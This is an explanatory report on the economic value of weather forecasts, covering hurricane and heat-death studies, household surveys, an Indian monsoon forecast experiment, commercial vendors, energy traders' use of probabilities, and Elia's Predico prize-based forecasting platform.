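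The $2 billion per hurricane is the value of faster improvement in forecasts, and some of that improvement may have come from computers and satellites, which were getting better for reasons unrelated to the hurricane program. NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024) includes a chart in which the average error falls steeply until about 2013 and then levels off. The program cost about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, while the estimated savings for the 26 hurricanes after 2007, at $2 billion each, total $52 billion. The program would have paid for itself if it had caused just 1% of the improvement.

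### Deaths on days hotter or colder than forecast

Ordinary heat and cold also kill people, and forecasts can help people prepare. In *Fatal Errors* (2023), Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine compared 12 years of American death records with the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts. Among days with the same actual temperature, more people died when the forecast had been too mild than when it had been accurate, but deaths did not fall when the forecast had been too extreme.

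Accuracy is valuable because of this asymmetry. Suppose that on a hot day a forecast five degrees too low leads to ten extra deaths, while one five degrees too high prevents none. A forecaster who makes both errors equally often then causes extra deaths on average, and a more accurate forecaster would save lives. If the forecast that was too high prevented ten deaths, the two errors would cancel out and greater accuracy would save nobody.

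Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine estimated that halving forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year. At $9.39 million per life, the value Molina and Rudik use for hurricane deaths under federal guidelines, that is worth about $21 billion a year. The dollar estimate is harder to defend than the estimate of lives saved, because many people who die in extreme temperatures are old or ill and might not have lived much longer.

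Death and damage records are useful because they show what happened to people who actually had the forecast, but they can't show what anyone would pay for it. Someone who avoids heatstroke because of a forecast has no bill to compare with the benefit, and probably doesn't know the forecast helped. The records also leave out everyday uses, such as deciding what to wear or whether to hold a wedding outdoors.

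### Asking households what they would pay

Economists can use surveys to value these everyday uses. They describe a service to a sample of people, name a price and ask whether the service would be worth that price. By varying the price, they can estimate how much the average person would pay.

Molina and colleagues surveyed 4,650 people in the areas affected by Hurricanes Florence and Michael in 2018. Respondents saw how the forecast for their own storm might have looked after another decade of improvement, then voted yes or no on an annual household tax for ten years, set at random between $1 and $50. They then voted on a second amount, 20% higher if they had said yes and 20% lower if they had said no. On average, households were willing to pay $28.89 a year for better wind forecasts, $26.07 for better forecasts of the storm's path and $21.63 for better rain forecasts.

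Over the decade this is $90 to $122 per person in vulnerable areas, discounting future payments by 2% a year. The range covers the three kinds of forecast and several definitions of a vulnerable area. Each figure is for one kind of forecast. Adding the figures for different kinds would overstate the value, because research that improves one forecast tends to improve the others.

Respondents valued wind forecasts most, but according to analyses that Molina and Rudik cite, flooding causes about 60% of hurricane damage. The answers may partly reflect which forecasts people know best, since the storm categories that news reports constantly use depend only on wind.

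Surveys have also produced much larger estimates of the value of weather forecasts in general. At the time of the first serious attempts, the federal forecasting budget was about $1.3 billion a year, or $13 per household. Lazo (*What Are Weather Forecasts Worth?*, 2003) pointed out that there was little reliable evidence on whether households got even that much value. Lazo and colleagues (*300 billion served*, 2009) used a 2006 national survey to estimate the value at $286 per household a year, or $31.5 billion in total.

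Lazo's *What's the Value of a Weather Forecast?* reports that a 2022 repeat of the survey gave a median of $898.50 per household, or $102.1 billion a year for the whole country. That is more than double the 2006 figure, even after inflation. Part of the increase probably comes from a change in the questionnaire. Lazo (2024), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty (CoFU) 2*, explains that the new survey added higher prices because the old ones had not gone high enough. Respondents who see a high price may assume the service is worth more. Even with the higher prices, Lazo had to extend the fitted line to estimate the price at which half of the respondents would say no.

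The survey also found that Americans look at about 317 billion forecasts a year, so the total comes to about 32 cents per forecast. That might be reasonable for a farmer deciding when to harvest, but it seems high for people who check the weather several times a day out of habit. The most common use in the survey was "simply to know" what the weather will be.

Stated values are hypothetical because respondents don't have to pay them. In experiments that compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay, the stated amount is usually higher. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 such studies in 2005 and found that the typical stated value was 1.35 times the actual payment. The average was 2.6 times, because some people overstated by much more. Respondents may also use their answers to show approval of government forecasting.

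Surveys can give lower estimates than other methods. Molina and Rudik report that survey-based studies value recent improvements in hurricane forecasts at about $300 million a year. Their own estimate is $2 billion per hurricane, or about $3.5 billion a year based on the 26 hurricanes that struck from 2008 to 2022. Households may not know how much damage a better forecast prevents. They also don't bear all of that damage, because insurers and the federal government pay much of the cost.

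### Giving farmers a monsoon forecast

A field experiment can show what people do with a forecast without relying on what they say. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana into three groups. They offered farmers in one group a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, farmers in another group insurance, and the rest neither. The forecast came more than a month ahead, early enough for farmers to change what they planted.

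The effect depended on what each farmer had expected. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had thought planted about a fifth less land. Those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent about a third more on seed, fertilizer and other supplies. An average across all the farmers would have hidden much of this, because some cut back while others expanded. Because the researchers chose the villages at random, the differences between groups are good evidence of the forecast's effect. If the farmers had sought out the forecast themselves, they might have been more skilled or better off to begin with.

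The researchers also measured what farmers would pay, using a procedure that gives people a reason to answer honestly. Each farmer names the most they would pay for the forecast, and the seller then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below that limit, the farmer buys the forecast at that price, so these farmers, unlike the American households, could end up paying. A farmer who names more than the forecast is worth to them risks overpaying, and one who names less risks missing a good deal.

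The farmers' offers may still be well below the value of the forecast. They had no record of the forecaster's accuracy, and a poor farmer may have little cash before planting even if the forecast would pay for itself by harvest. They could also expect to hear the forecast from a neighbor, like the growers in the frost example. Offers from one season can't show what farmers would pay after several years of seeing whether the forecast was right.

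The experiment also covered only one state, and the monsoon behaves differently elsewhere in India. As with the frost warnings, the forecast might be worth less to each farmer if millions used it instead of a few thousand.

In 2025 India's government texted about 38 million farmers free monsoon forecasts produced with AI models. The economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the program, estimated that such schemes could earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. The ratio is so high partly because text messages cost very little to send and others had already paid for most of the weather observations and models.

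### Benefits compared with public spending

Here are three estimates of the annual benefit of forecasts in the United States, compared with the annual cost of producing them:

| Estimate | Annual benefit | Annual cost | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rudik: faster improvement in hurricane wind forecasts | $3.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $0.70 |
| Lazo and colleagues: all forecasts, 2006 survey | $31.5 billion | $5.1 billion | $6 |
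| Lazo: all forecasts, 2022 survey | $102.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $19 |

The cost in the second row also includes private spending. The other two rows use the 2018 federal total, which comes from a different year than the benefits.

The first estimate includes only one kind of improvement for one kind of storm, yet it comes close to the cost of all federal weather spending. Molina and Rudik get a more favorable result by comparing the savings from a single hurricane with the Weather Service's annual budget, which is about half of that spending. But that budget leaves out satellites, without which the forecasts would be much worse.

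The surveys cover every household use of a forecast, but they rely on what people say they would pay. If households overstated their value by a factor of 2.6, the 2022 figure would fall to $39 billion and the benefit to about $7 per dollar spent. That is probably a better guide than the unadjusted $19, though the true number could easily be half or twice as much. The surveys also leave out most of the benefits to businesses, such as airlines and electricity companies.

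These ratios don't show whether the government should spend more. The 2022 survey estimated the value of current forecasts, and the first dollars spent on forecasting, such as those for basic observations, probably do far more good than the last. Molina and Rudik's method is more useful for budget decisions because it estimates the gain from reducing errors further. To decide whether to fund a new satellite, an agency would also need to know how much the satellite would reduce errors.

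### Why taxpayers pay

The simplest reason to fund forecasts publicly is that they cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to share. A weather service needs the same satellites and computers for a thousand users as for a hundred million. Any price high enough to cover those costs would exclude some people who would have benefited, as the licence fee did in the invented ECMWF example. Charging would also be difficult because forecasts are easy to pass on.

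Forecasts also benefit people who never look at them. An evacuation order protects residents who have not checked the weather, and a town that prepares well needs less help from the rest of the country. The federal government spent about $45 billion on protection and recovery in the 31 hurricanes, so it is one of the forecasts' main users and saves money when they improve.

Public funding also has disadvantages. A publicly funded weather service can't learn from lost sales that its forecasts are poor or too expensive, so it has to rely on verification scores, user complaints and studies like these. The people who benefit most also pay no more than others with the same tax bill. An electricity trader who makes millions from ECMWF's ensemble pays no more for the data than a student who downloads it for a thesis.

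Private vendors can charge only for what the free public forecast lacks, but they also use its data in their own products, so much of the public money subsidizes them. Some of that subsidy reaches their customers as lower prices. Vendors depend heavily on the public network because few companies could afford their own satellites, weather balloons and ocean buoys. Because the network benefits many countries, weather services exchange observations free of charge under international agreements.

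## Commercial weather forecasts and the traders who use them

A company whose weather forecasts are better than the free public ones can sell them to subscribers. It can also keep them private and bet on the prices of natural gas, electricity and crops, which all depend on the weather.

### What the vendors sell

The best-known vendors sell much more than probabilities. The Weather Company runs weather.com and a popular phone app, which earn money from advertising, and it has a deal with the prediction market Kalshi. IBM sold The Weather Company in 2024 to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for up to about $1.1 billion. DTN, based in Minnesota, sells forecasts to farmers, utilities and shipping companies, along with fuel and crop prices. It sold for about $900 million in 2017. Tomorrow.io, a Boston company, turns forecasts into alerts, such as a warning to an airline's ground crew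 to prepare to de-ice planes. In 2021 it agreed to a merger that valued it at $1.2 billion, but the deal was canceled a few months later.

Vendors that serve energy companies are more likely to sell explicit probabilities. Atmospheric G2 has more than 3,500 users and offers 15-day forecasts, estimates of wind and solar output, and an index of forecast risk. About 46% of its customers are in energy, 43% are other businesses affected by weather, and 9% are in finance and insurance. Spire's *How weather-driven volatility in energy markets creates profit opportunities* advertises ensembles of 30 and 200 simulated forecasts. Amperon (2026) sells forecasts that include percentiles for European electricity demand up to seven months ahead.

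An electricity supplier might use the percentiles to decide how much power to buy before it knows how much its customers will use. Suppose each megawatt-hour (MWh) it is short costs an extra €30, and each one left over loses €10. It should keep buying as long as the chance of needing the next MWh is above 25%, because at 25% the expected saving (25% of €30) equals the expected loss (75% of €10). The best amount is therefore the 75th percentile of demand. A supplier that bought the average forecast would run short too often.

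Vendors rarely publish prices, and most are private companies that don't report their revenue.

### WindBorne's forecasts and its customers

WindBorne Systems, a California startup, flies weather balloons that drift for weeks and collect readings in places that weather stations can't reach. By August 2026, it had about 600 in the air at a time. The readings feed an AI model, WeatherMesh, whose latest version came out in June. *This Weather Startup Is Beating the World's Top Forecaster* (Small, 2026) reports that WeatherMesh is more accurate than ECMWF's forecasts and updates every hour instead of every six hours.

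In August WindBorne raised $37 million at a valuation of $250 million, bringing its total funding to more than $62 million. The company announced that its revenue had tripled in twelve months but did not disclose the amount. Dina (2026), in *WindBorne's AI beats the government's weather forecasts*, describes turning forecasting into a business as now harder for the company than the forecasting itself.

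WindBorne's customers so far are mostly government agencies, which mainly want its measurements. The National Weather Service buys its data, and the US Air Force and Navy pay for research. In October the company won an Air Force deal for balloon data worth up to $49 million (Udinmwen (2026), in *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye*). Spire also booked about $39 million in government contracts in August, including $28 million from NOAA for satellite measurements of the atmosphere (Griffith (2026), in *Spire Global Stacks Four Government Weather Contracts in a Single Month*).

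Measurements are easier to sell to a weather service than forecasts are. The service already has its own forecasting models, and good new readings can improve them. It can also check a balloon's temperature reading against a nearby instrument the same day, but it needs hundreds of forecasts to establish a forecaster's skill.

But NOAA feeds the observations it buys from WindBorne into its Global Forecast System, which anyone can use for free. The more they improve that forecast, the less WindBorne can charge for its own. Free alternatives were improving anyway, since ECMWF opened its full real-time catalogue in October 2025. A month later, Google DeepMind released WeatherNext 2, an AI model with tools for energy traders (Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Latest AI Weather Model Targets Energy Traders* (2025)).

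A lead on public benchmarks may also matter little to a particular customer, such as a gas trader who cares mainly about cold snaps in the cities that burn the most gas. Finney, a consultant who studies forecasts for energy companies, made a similar point in a 2026 conference abstract, saying that AI models have impressive overall statistics but that their usefulness in daily work is less clear.

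WindBorne's announcement names trading firms among its earliest commercial customers. They have more reason than most businesses to pay for a small improvement.

### Why a trader needs the probability

Suppose a trader can bet at even money that next week will be colder than a certain temperature, and a calibrated forecast gives that a 55% chance. The bet is favorable, but staking everything would eventually lead to ruin. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake for the fastest long-run growth. If the trader stakes a fraction f of their capital, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm:

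growth per bet = 0.55 × ln(1 + f) + 0.45 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.1, and for any probability p above one half the best stake is 2p − 1. Here the growth rate comes to 0.5% of capital per bet. The average profit is higher, at 1% of capital, but the swings cost the trader about half of it in the long run. (A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original capital.)

The dollar value of the forecast therefore depends on the trader's capital. A trader with $1 million gains about $5,000 per bet, and a fund with $1 billion gains about $5 million from the same forecast. The first grower in the frost example could gain at most $8,000 a night, however good the forecast.

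The trader also uses more of the information in a probability. A grower with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 does the same thing at 25% as at 40%, but a trader changes the stake with every change in the forecast:

| Probability of winning | Best stake (share of capital) | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 52% | 4% | 0.08% |
| 55% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.01% |

Doubling a bet's margin over a 50% chance of winning roughly quadruples the growth in the trader's capital. Suppose a forecaster's recommended bets win 55% of the time overall, but half have a 60% chance and half have a 50% chance. A trader who hears only the recommendations would stake 10% of their capital on each and grow it by 0.5% per bet. A trader who also knew the probabilities could stake 20% on the 60% bets and skip the others, for average growth of 1% per recommended bet.

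Calibration also matters more to the trader. If the forecaster says 60% when the true chance is 55%, the trader stakes 20%, twice the right amount, and long-run growth falls to slightly below zero even though the trader wins more bets than they lose.

### A test in the German electricity market

The strongest available evidence on trading with ensemble spread comes from Stanger, Finney and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising the use of ensemble information in numerical weather forecasts*. They converted ECMWF's 51-member forecasts of wind over Germany from March 2016 to August 2018 into forecasts of the country's wind power. They fitted the conversion on alternate days and tested it on the other days.

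Their simulated trader takes advantage of the fact that wind power lowers the price of electricity. If the trader expects more wind than the market does, they sell electricity today for delivery tomorrow and buy it back tomorrow at a lower price. If they expect less wind, they do the opposite. Stanger and colleagues estimated that the price falls by €44.80 per MWh as wind output rises from zero to full capacity, and they set the usual trade at 100 MWh:

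profit = (market's forecast error − trader's forecast error) × €44.80 × 100

The errors are measured as shares of wind capacity. If the market forecast is 25%, the trader's forecast is 45% and actual output is 50%, the trader's profit is (0.25 − 0.05) × €4,480, or €896.

Most of the strategies traded 100 MWh every day. Another used the ensemble average as its forecast but traded more when the 51 simulations agreed closely and less when they were far apart. If the spread was half its normal size, it traded 200 MWh. It made more than every fixed-size strategy at every lead time tested. It rarely did worse on any one day, and it made much larger profits on days when the weather was easy to predict. One fixed-size strategy used the same average forecast, so the extra profit over that strategy came from using the spread to set the trade size.

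At three hours ahead, the spread strategy earned almost twice as much as a perfect forecast would have, because the simulations were too similar at that range and the average trade grew well beyond 100 MWh. Stanger and colleagues call these profits spurious and consider the results beyond three days the most reliable. This is the same kind of error as forecasting 60% when the true probability is 55%, though the oversized trades happened to make money in this simulation.

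Several features of the test make the profits look larger than a real trader could expect. The simulated market used only the historical average for the time of year, while real electricity traders all have ECMWF's forecasts. The researchers also calculated the profits over three months that they chose because wind output varied so much. They assumed that wind alone moved the price, although it explained only about a quarter of the price variation in their data.

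The profit formula doesn't exactly measure the cash from a trade, either. In the example above, the trader would earn €1,120 by selling 100 MWh at a price based on 25% wind and buying it back at a price based on 50%. A trader who had forecast only 30% would have made the same trade and earned the same €1,120, but their profit under the formula is just €224 because their forecast was less accurate. The study is therefore good evidence that ensemble spread shows when to trust a forecast, but it doesn't show how much money a trader could make by using it.

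### When rivals have the same forecast

A trader profits only from the gap between their forecast and the market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the week is cold, and a forecast gives that a 55% chance. The contract costs 50 cents when nobody has the forecast. For simplicity, assume that each $1 billion fund trading on the forecast raises the price by one cent, and that all the funds pay the final price.

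| Funds with the forecast | Price | Best stake | Gain per fund | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51¢ | 8.2% | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| 2 | 52¢ | 6.3% | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |
| 3 | 53¢ | 4.3% | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 4 | 54¢ | 2.2% | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 5 | 55¢ | 0% | $0 | $0 |

With three funds, the gap is half as wide as with one, but each fund gains only a quarter as much. A vendor who could charge the full value would earn the most with two subscribers. If it had $1 billion of its own, it could keep $3.2 million without having to find customers or convince them of its skill.

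Atmospheric G2 says its main screen is on display in almost every energy trading room in North America and Europe, so its subscribers are often looking at the same numbers as their rivals. The company acknowledges in *Energy Traders Can Now Build Their Own Weather Forecasts* (2026) that shared forecasts make it hard for a trading firm to stand out. It now sells WeatherMaker, software that lets traders combine several sources into a private forecast.

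Traders can also profit from a shared forecast by getting it first. Bloomberg's *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded* describes traders across Europe getting up to refresh their browsers when ECMWF's overnight forecast comes out. ECMWF's AI model produces a raw forecast in about three minutes, compared with 30 for the conventional one, a difference that can matter to a trader.

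Atmospheric G2 sells a service, ForecastEdge, that predicts whether ECMWF's next ensemble forecast will be warmer or colder than the last. Atmospheric G2's *ForecastEdge* (2025) reports that the service got the direction right 70% of the time in Europe in the 2024–25 heating season. For the United States, Atmospheric G2's *ForecastEdge North America Power* (2026) reports 60–70% for temperatures 8 to 14 days ahead.

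These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure accuracy in predicting forecasts, not profit. Traders evidently can't bet at even money on the direction every day, since a 70% record would then let them grow their capital by about 8% a day, or more than 200,000-fold over a 150-day winter. Prices probably already anticipate many of the changes, and others are too small to cover the cost of trading.

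Traders who rely on the same forecast can also lose more when it is wrong. In October 2026 hedge funds bet heavily that natural gas prices would fall, because forecasters expected a strong El Niño to bring a mild winter. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds build record US natural gas shorts on mild winter forecasts* calls the bet the largest on record, while Marcellus Drilling News' *Wall Street Bets Against Winter (and NatGas)* (2026) calls it the largest in more than six years. The price presumably already reflects much of that outlook. If the winter turns cold, the funds will have to buy gas to close their bets, and buying at the same time will push the price higher. According to Marcellus Drilling News, funds lost badly on a similar bet in January.

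### Citadel's weather team

Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, is the best-known trader that makes its own forecasts. In 2018 it hired the head of Cumulus, a weather-focused trading firm, along with about 20 traders and analysts. By March 2025 it had about two dozen weather specialists, Bloomberg reported. Millennium had between five and ten, Squarepoint had at least six, and Jane Street and DV Trading had recently hired their own. Top candidates could earn between $750,000 and $1 million a year, compared with a median of about $93,000 for atmospheric scientists in the United States.

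These salaries are small next to Citadel's commodities profits, which were $8 billion in 2022 and about $4 billion in each of the next two years, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Heads for Lowest Gain Since 2018 as Gas Profits Fall* (2025). If all two dozen specialists earned $1 million a year, the team would cost $24 million, or 0.6% of a $4 billion profit.

Natural gas trading produced much of that $4 billion, but the forecasts should not get most of the credit, because Citadel also stores and transports gas. Bloomberg's *Citadel defies commodities slump to rack up $4 billion in gains* (2024) calls that business a key source of profits. A firm with storage can buy gas when it is cheap and hold it until winter, and it learns about supply from its own operations. The $8 billion year followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made gas prices more volatile than they had ever been.

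In 2025 Citadel still had its weather team, but its gas bets went badly and it made only a small profit on commodities. Its flagship fund returned 10.3%, its lowest annual return since 2018, according to Hedgeweek. Almost all of Citadel's main rivals struggled in energy too. Gas prices in Europe had calmed down, and sudden changes in US tariffs and diplomacy made it harder to hold a bet long enough to profit. Nothing suggests that the firms' meteorologists had become worse.

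Nobody outside Citadel can say how much the forecasts earn. If they produced 1% of the profit in a $4 billion year, that would be $40 million, enough to pay for the team. The salaries suggest that Citadel expects the forecasts to earn at least roughly that much, but the contribution could be ten times larger. Even the firms may not know how much of their profit comes from forecasts. Ramsey Stephan of DV Energy told Bloomberg that weather forecasting had helped its trading, but that applying a forecast to a trade "requires its own unique skill".

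The value also grows with capital only up to a limit. Citadel's flagship fund gained 15.3% in the first ten months of 2026, and the firm plans to return about $3.5 billion of the year's profits to investors. It returned roughly $33 billion between 2017 and 2025, according to *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026). Citadel would have little reason to return this money if it could invest it as profitably as the rest of its capital.

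### Selling a forecast or trading on it

In *Hedge Funds Need to Know the Weather* (2025), the financial columnist Matt Levine describes the appeal of trading. Someone who knows something that others don't can profit from it on a financial market without building a product or hiring a sales force. Traders also don't have to prove a forecast's quality to customers, because a good forecast shows up in their own profits.

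But this requires capital. A forecaster with $1 million who found 20 independent bets a year like the 55% one would make about $100,000, roughly the median salary for an atmospheric scientist. They would need $10 million of their own to make the $1 million that a hedge fund might pay. WindBorne would have made about $6 million a year if it had kept all $62 million of its funding as trading capital, but it would have had no funding left to pay for its balloons.

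Forecasters can sell their forecasts to a single buyer with capital by taking a job at a hedge fund. The fund gets exclusive use of the forecasts and may require its scientists to sign agreements not to publish their findings. Cumulus instead raised money from investors. *Cumulus Energy Fund*, a profile in the trade publication *Risk*, attributes the fund's edge to accurate weather prediction. The fund won an award for hedge funds smaller than $100 million. Citadel, which later hired the head of Cumulus, had hundreds of times as much to invest.

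Vendors like WindBorne can do well by selling to customers who don't compete with one another, such as an airline and an orchard. A vendor could also trade on its forecasts while selling them, but its subscribers in energy markets would then have to wonder whether it had traded first.

Forecasts that funds keep private don't help the public prepare for dangerous weather. Andrea Lopez Lang, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who used to consult for hedge funds, told Bloomberg that "you have a moral obligation to share that information" when a prediction concerns harm to people. Some firms do let their scientists publish basic research, partly because it makes the fund look more credible.

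## A grid operator that pays forecasters by their scores

Elia, which runs Belgium's high-voltage electricity grid, buys wind and solar forecasts through Predico, an online platform where forecasters compete for prizes. The prize for each place in the rankings is public, whereas weather vendors rarely publish their prices and trading firms keep their forecasts to themselves. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, built the platform. INESC TEC's *The platform that seeks to revolutionise the forecasting of energy production* traces Predico to a 2021 prototype.

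### Why an operator needs a range

Electricity production and consumption have to match at every moment. The grid's frequency rises when production exceeds consumption and falls when production is too low. Operators correct the difference with reserve power from plants or batteries that stand ready to change their output at short notice. In *More control energy on account of the solar boom?* (Graber, 2025), Bastian Schwark, who heads market operations at the Swiss grid operator, says that precise forecasts can help reduce the cost of these corrections.

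Suppose the best single forecast of wind power for noon tomorrow is 1,000 megawatts (MW). In settled weather there might be a 10% chance that output falls below 900 MW, and in changeable weather a 10% chance that it falls below 400 MW. An operator that wants enough reserve to cover the shortfall nine times out of ten needs 100 MW in settled weather and 600 MW in changeable weather. If it has only the 1,000 MW forecast, it will either pay for reserve it doesn't need or risk running short.

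The top of the range also matters because Belgium can have more electricity than it can use or export on sunny weekends, when factories and offices use little power. Elia's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that solar output well above the forecast would then make the grid very hard to manage.

### What Predico pays

Forecasters on Predico submit three quantile forecasts, Q10, Q50 and Q90, for every 15-minute interval. Output should fall below Q10 10% of the time, below Q50 50% of the time and below Q90 90% of the time, so 80% of outcomes should fall between Q10 and Q90.

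Predico's *Elia Program* sets out the prizes. Each resource, such as Belgium's offshore wind farms, has a prize pool of €7,000 a month, or €84,000 a year. Half rewards the Q50 forecast and half the Q10–Q90 range. Elia splits each half equally between day-ahead forecasts, due at 10:00 the day before, and intraday forecasts, which cover the next 24 hours and can be updated every hour. That makes four pots of €1,750 a month, which Elia divides like this:

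| Prize, per pot per month | Q50 forecast | Q10–Q90 range |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | €280 | €300 |
| 2nd place | €180 | €200 |
| 3rd place | €125 | €150 |
| 4th place | €100 | €120 |
| 5th place | €90 | €105 |
| 6th to 10th place | €70 each | €70 each |
| 11th place | €25 | €25 |
| Smallest peak error among the top five | €100 | none |
| Daily prizes | €500 | €500 |

A forecaster's place depends on their average score over the month. The five best forecasts each day win daily prizes, with 40% going to the winner and 5% to fifth place.

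A forecaster who came first in everything, every day, would win €2,160 a month, or €25,920 a year, which is 31% of the pool. One who won every monthly ranking but only a fifth of the daily prizes and no bonus would earn €18,720 a year. A forecaster who always finished sixth would get €280 a month plus any daily prizes. Forecasts for two to ten days ahead earn nothing for now, although Predico says they help newcomers build a track record.

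The German grid operator 50Hertz, which belongs to the same group as Elia, has since joined. Predico's *50Hertz Program* offers the same €7,000 a month for each of two resources, wind and solar in eastern Germany, but only for day-ahead forecasts. Winning every prize on these two and on Elia's original two, Belgian offshore wind and solar, would bring in about €104,000 a year, not far above the median salary of an atmospheric scientist in the United States.

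### How to score a range

A good range is narrow but still contains the outcome. The interval score measures both:

interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome misses it

Lower scores are better. If the range is 800–1,200 MW and the outcome is 1,250 MW, the score is 400 + 10 × 50 = 900. Here is how other ranges would have done with the same outcome:

| Range | Width | Miss | Score |
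|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,100 MW | 100 | 150 | 1,600 |
| 800–1,200 MW | 400 | 50 | 900 |
| 500–1,500 MW | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 900–1,300 MW | 400 | 0 | 400 |

With a multiplier of 10, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting their true Q10 and Q90. Raising the top of the range by 1 MW always adds 1 to the score, but it removes 10 whenever the outcome is above the range. Raising the top therefore lowers the expected score until the chance of an outcome above the range falls to 10%, which happens at the forecaster's true Q90. The same argument puts the bottom of the range at Q10. The interval score is thus a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score for yes/no events. The general formula in *Interval Score* sets the multiplier to 2 divided by the share of outcomes that the range should miss, which here is 2 / 0.2 = 10.

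Predico's *Evaluation* names the Mean Winkler Interval (MWI) as its measure for ranges but gives no formula. MAPIE's *Theoretical Description*, the manual of a statistics package, defines the MWI as the average of the range's width plus a penalty for misses, which is the interval score averaged over many forecasts. Predico used to rank ranges by pinball loss, which penalizes errors in Q10 and Q90 separately. Adding the two penalties and multiplying by ten gives exactly the interval score, so the switch to the MWI should not have changed who won.

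### Whether the prizes reward honest forecasts

Predico scores the Q50 (median) forecast by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the day's average squared error. RMSE rewards forecasting the mean, which can differ from the median.

Suppose everyone expects a storm to cut offshore wind output from 2,000 MW to 500 MW for a fifth of tomorrow, but nobody knows when. The median forecast for any given quarter of an hour is 2,000 MW, because output is more likely than not to be at that level. A forecaster who honestly submits 2,000 MW all day would have an RMSE of 671 MW. One who submits the average, 1,700 MW, would have an RMSE of 600 MW and rank higher, even though output will never be 1,700 MW. The average and the median are close in most weather, so this flaw probably matters mainly on stormy days, when the operator most needs to know what the forecasts mean.

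Witkowski and colleagues (2021) also warn, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, that contests with only one or a few prizes can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Suppose that everyone on Predico has the same information and honestly submits a range of 800–1,200 MW, except one gambler who submits 900–1,100 MW. If outcomes follow a bell curve around 1,000 MW, the gambler's average score is worse, at about 690 against 550 for the others, but the narrow range beats the honest one about 56% of the time. If each day has a single outcome, the gambler comes first on most days and last on the rest, and collects about €112 a month in daily prizes from one pot.

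The monthly ranking discourages this, because the gambler's average score over a month will nearly always be the worst. With 11 equally skilled forecasters, an honest one could expect an equal share of the pot, €159 a month, while the gambler would make about €140. With 20 forecasters, an honest forecaster's share falls to €88, and gambling pays better. Forecasters who expect to finish twelfth or lower also have little to lose by gambling.

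The original scheme was easier to exploit. Predico's *Participation Rulebook* gave half the money to the top five by rank, with the same 40% for the winner. In June 2025 Elia moved most of the money to the monthly rankings, partly to reduce the effect of "lucky" days.

A buyer could remove the incentive to gamble by paying for scores instead of ranks. If each forecaster's payment rises in proportion to the gap between their score and the others' average, forecasters maximize their expected payment by being honest, because honesty gives them the best expected score and they can't change the others' scores. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes a market for wind forecasts designed on this principle. The payments would be harder to explain than first and second prizes, and forecasters of similar skill would be paid about the same.

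Even if every forecaster reports honestly, ranking them by score can reward the wrong ones, because Elia combines their forecasts. Suppose A and B both predict 100 MW too much, and C predicts 150 MW too little. Averaging A and B leaves an error of 100 MW, but averaging A and C cuts it to 25 MW, so C contributes the most despite having the worst score. Predico's original rules paid the other half of the money for each forecaster's contribution to the combined forecast, but the current rules dropped this. Vitali and Pinson explain that such payments better reflect the value of a forecaster's information, but are hard to reconcile with honest reporting when the buyer has a fixed budget. Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, propose paying partly for score and partly for improving the buyer's own forecast.

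### Results after a year

Predico's combined forecast gives more weight to forecasters who scored well over the previous five days. Before combining the forecasts, software removes submissions that look very different from the rest. Predico's *Our forecasting models* gives the example of someone sending their Q90 in place of their Q50.

Carstens, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Forecasting Platform*, compared the combined day-ahead forecasts with the ones Elia was already using for Belgian offshore wind and solar. The combined forecasts had a 6–8% lower root mean squared error (RMSE) and a 7–14% lower MWI, which scores the forecast ranges. Carstens works at Elia and the other researchers at INESC TEC, so they have an interest in the platform's success, but the measurements of actual output are public.

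It is less clear how much of the gain came from the competition. Averaging several independent forecasts usually reduces errors, and Elia could have done that by contracting two or three vendors. Elia also publishes its existing forecast, so competitors could use it as a starting point. Elia may therefore have paid for an improvement on its existing forecast without learning whether it could drop that forecast.

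### Prize money compared with ordinary fees

Grid operators usually buy forecasts under contract. Alberta's operator, AESO, gets its day-ahead forecasts from the German company Energy & Meteo Systems. AESO's *Day Ahead Wind & Solar Power Forecast vs. Actual Wind & Solar* reports an average error of 6.0% for October 2024. Those forecasts also include a range, so Predico's customers are not alone in wanting one. Carstens and colleagues criticise such contracts as expensive, opaque and hard for small forecasters to win, and say they give vendors little reason to keep improving.

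Grid operators rarely disclose what they pay vendors, but California's operator charges wind and solar plants a forecasting fee of up to $0.10 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to cover its costs. Belgium's offshore wind farms produce roughly 8 million MWh a year, so the same fee would raise up to $800,000 a year from them. Predico's €84,000 is about one euro cent per MWh.

The comparison understates Predico's relative cost. California's fee covers separate forecasts for each plant and the work of checking them, while Elia's forecasters predict one total for the whole coast. The prize pool also leaves out the cost of running the platform. According to Predico's *Rewards*, some forecasters receive fixed payments and don't compete for the prizes. If the combined forecast relies on them, those payments add to Elia's cost.

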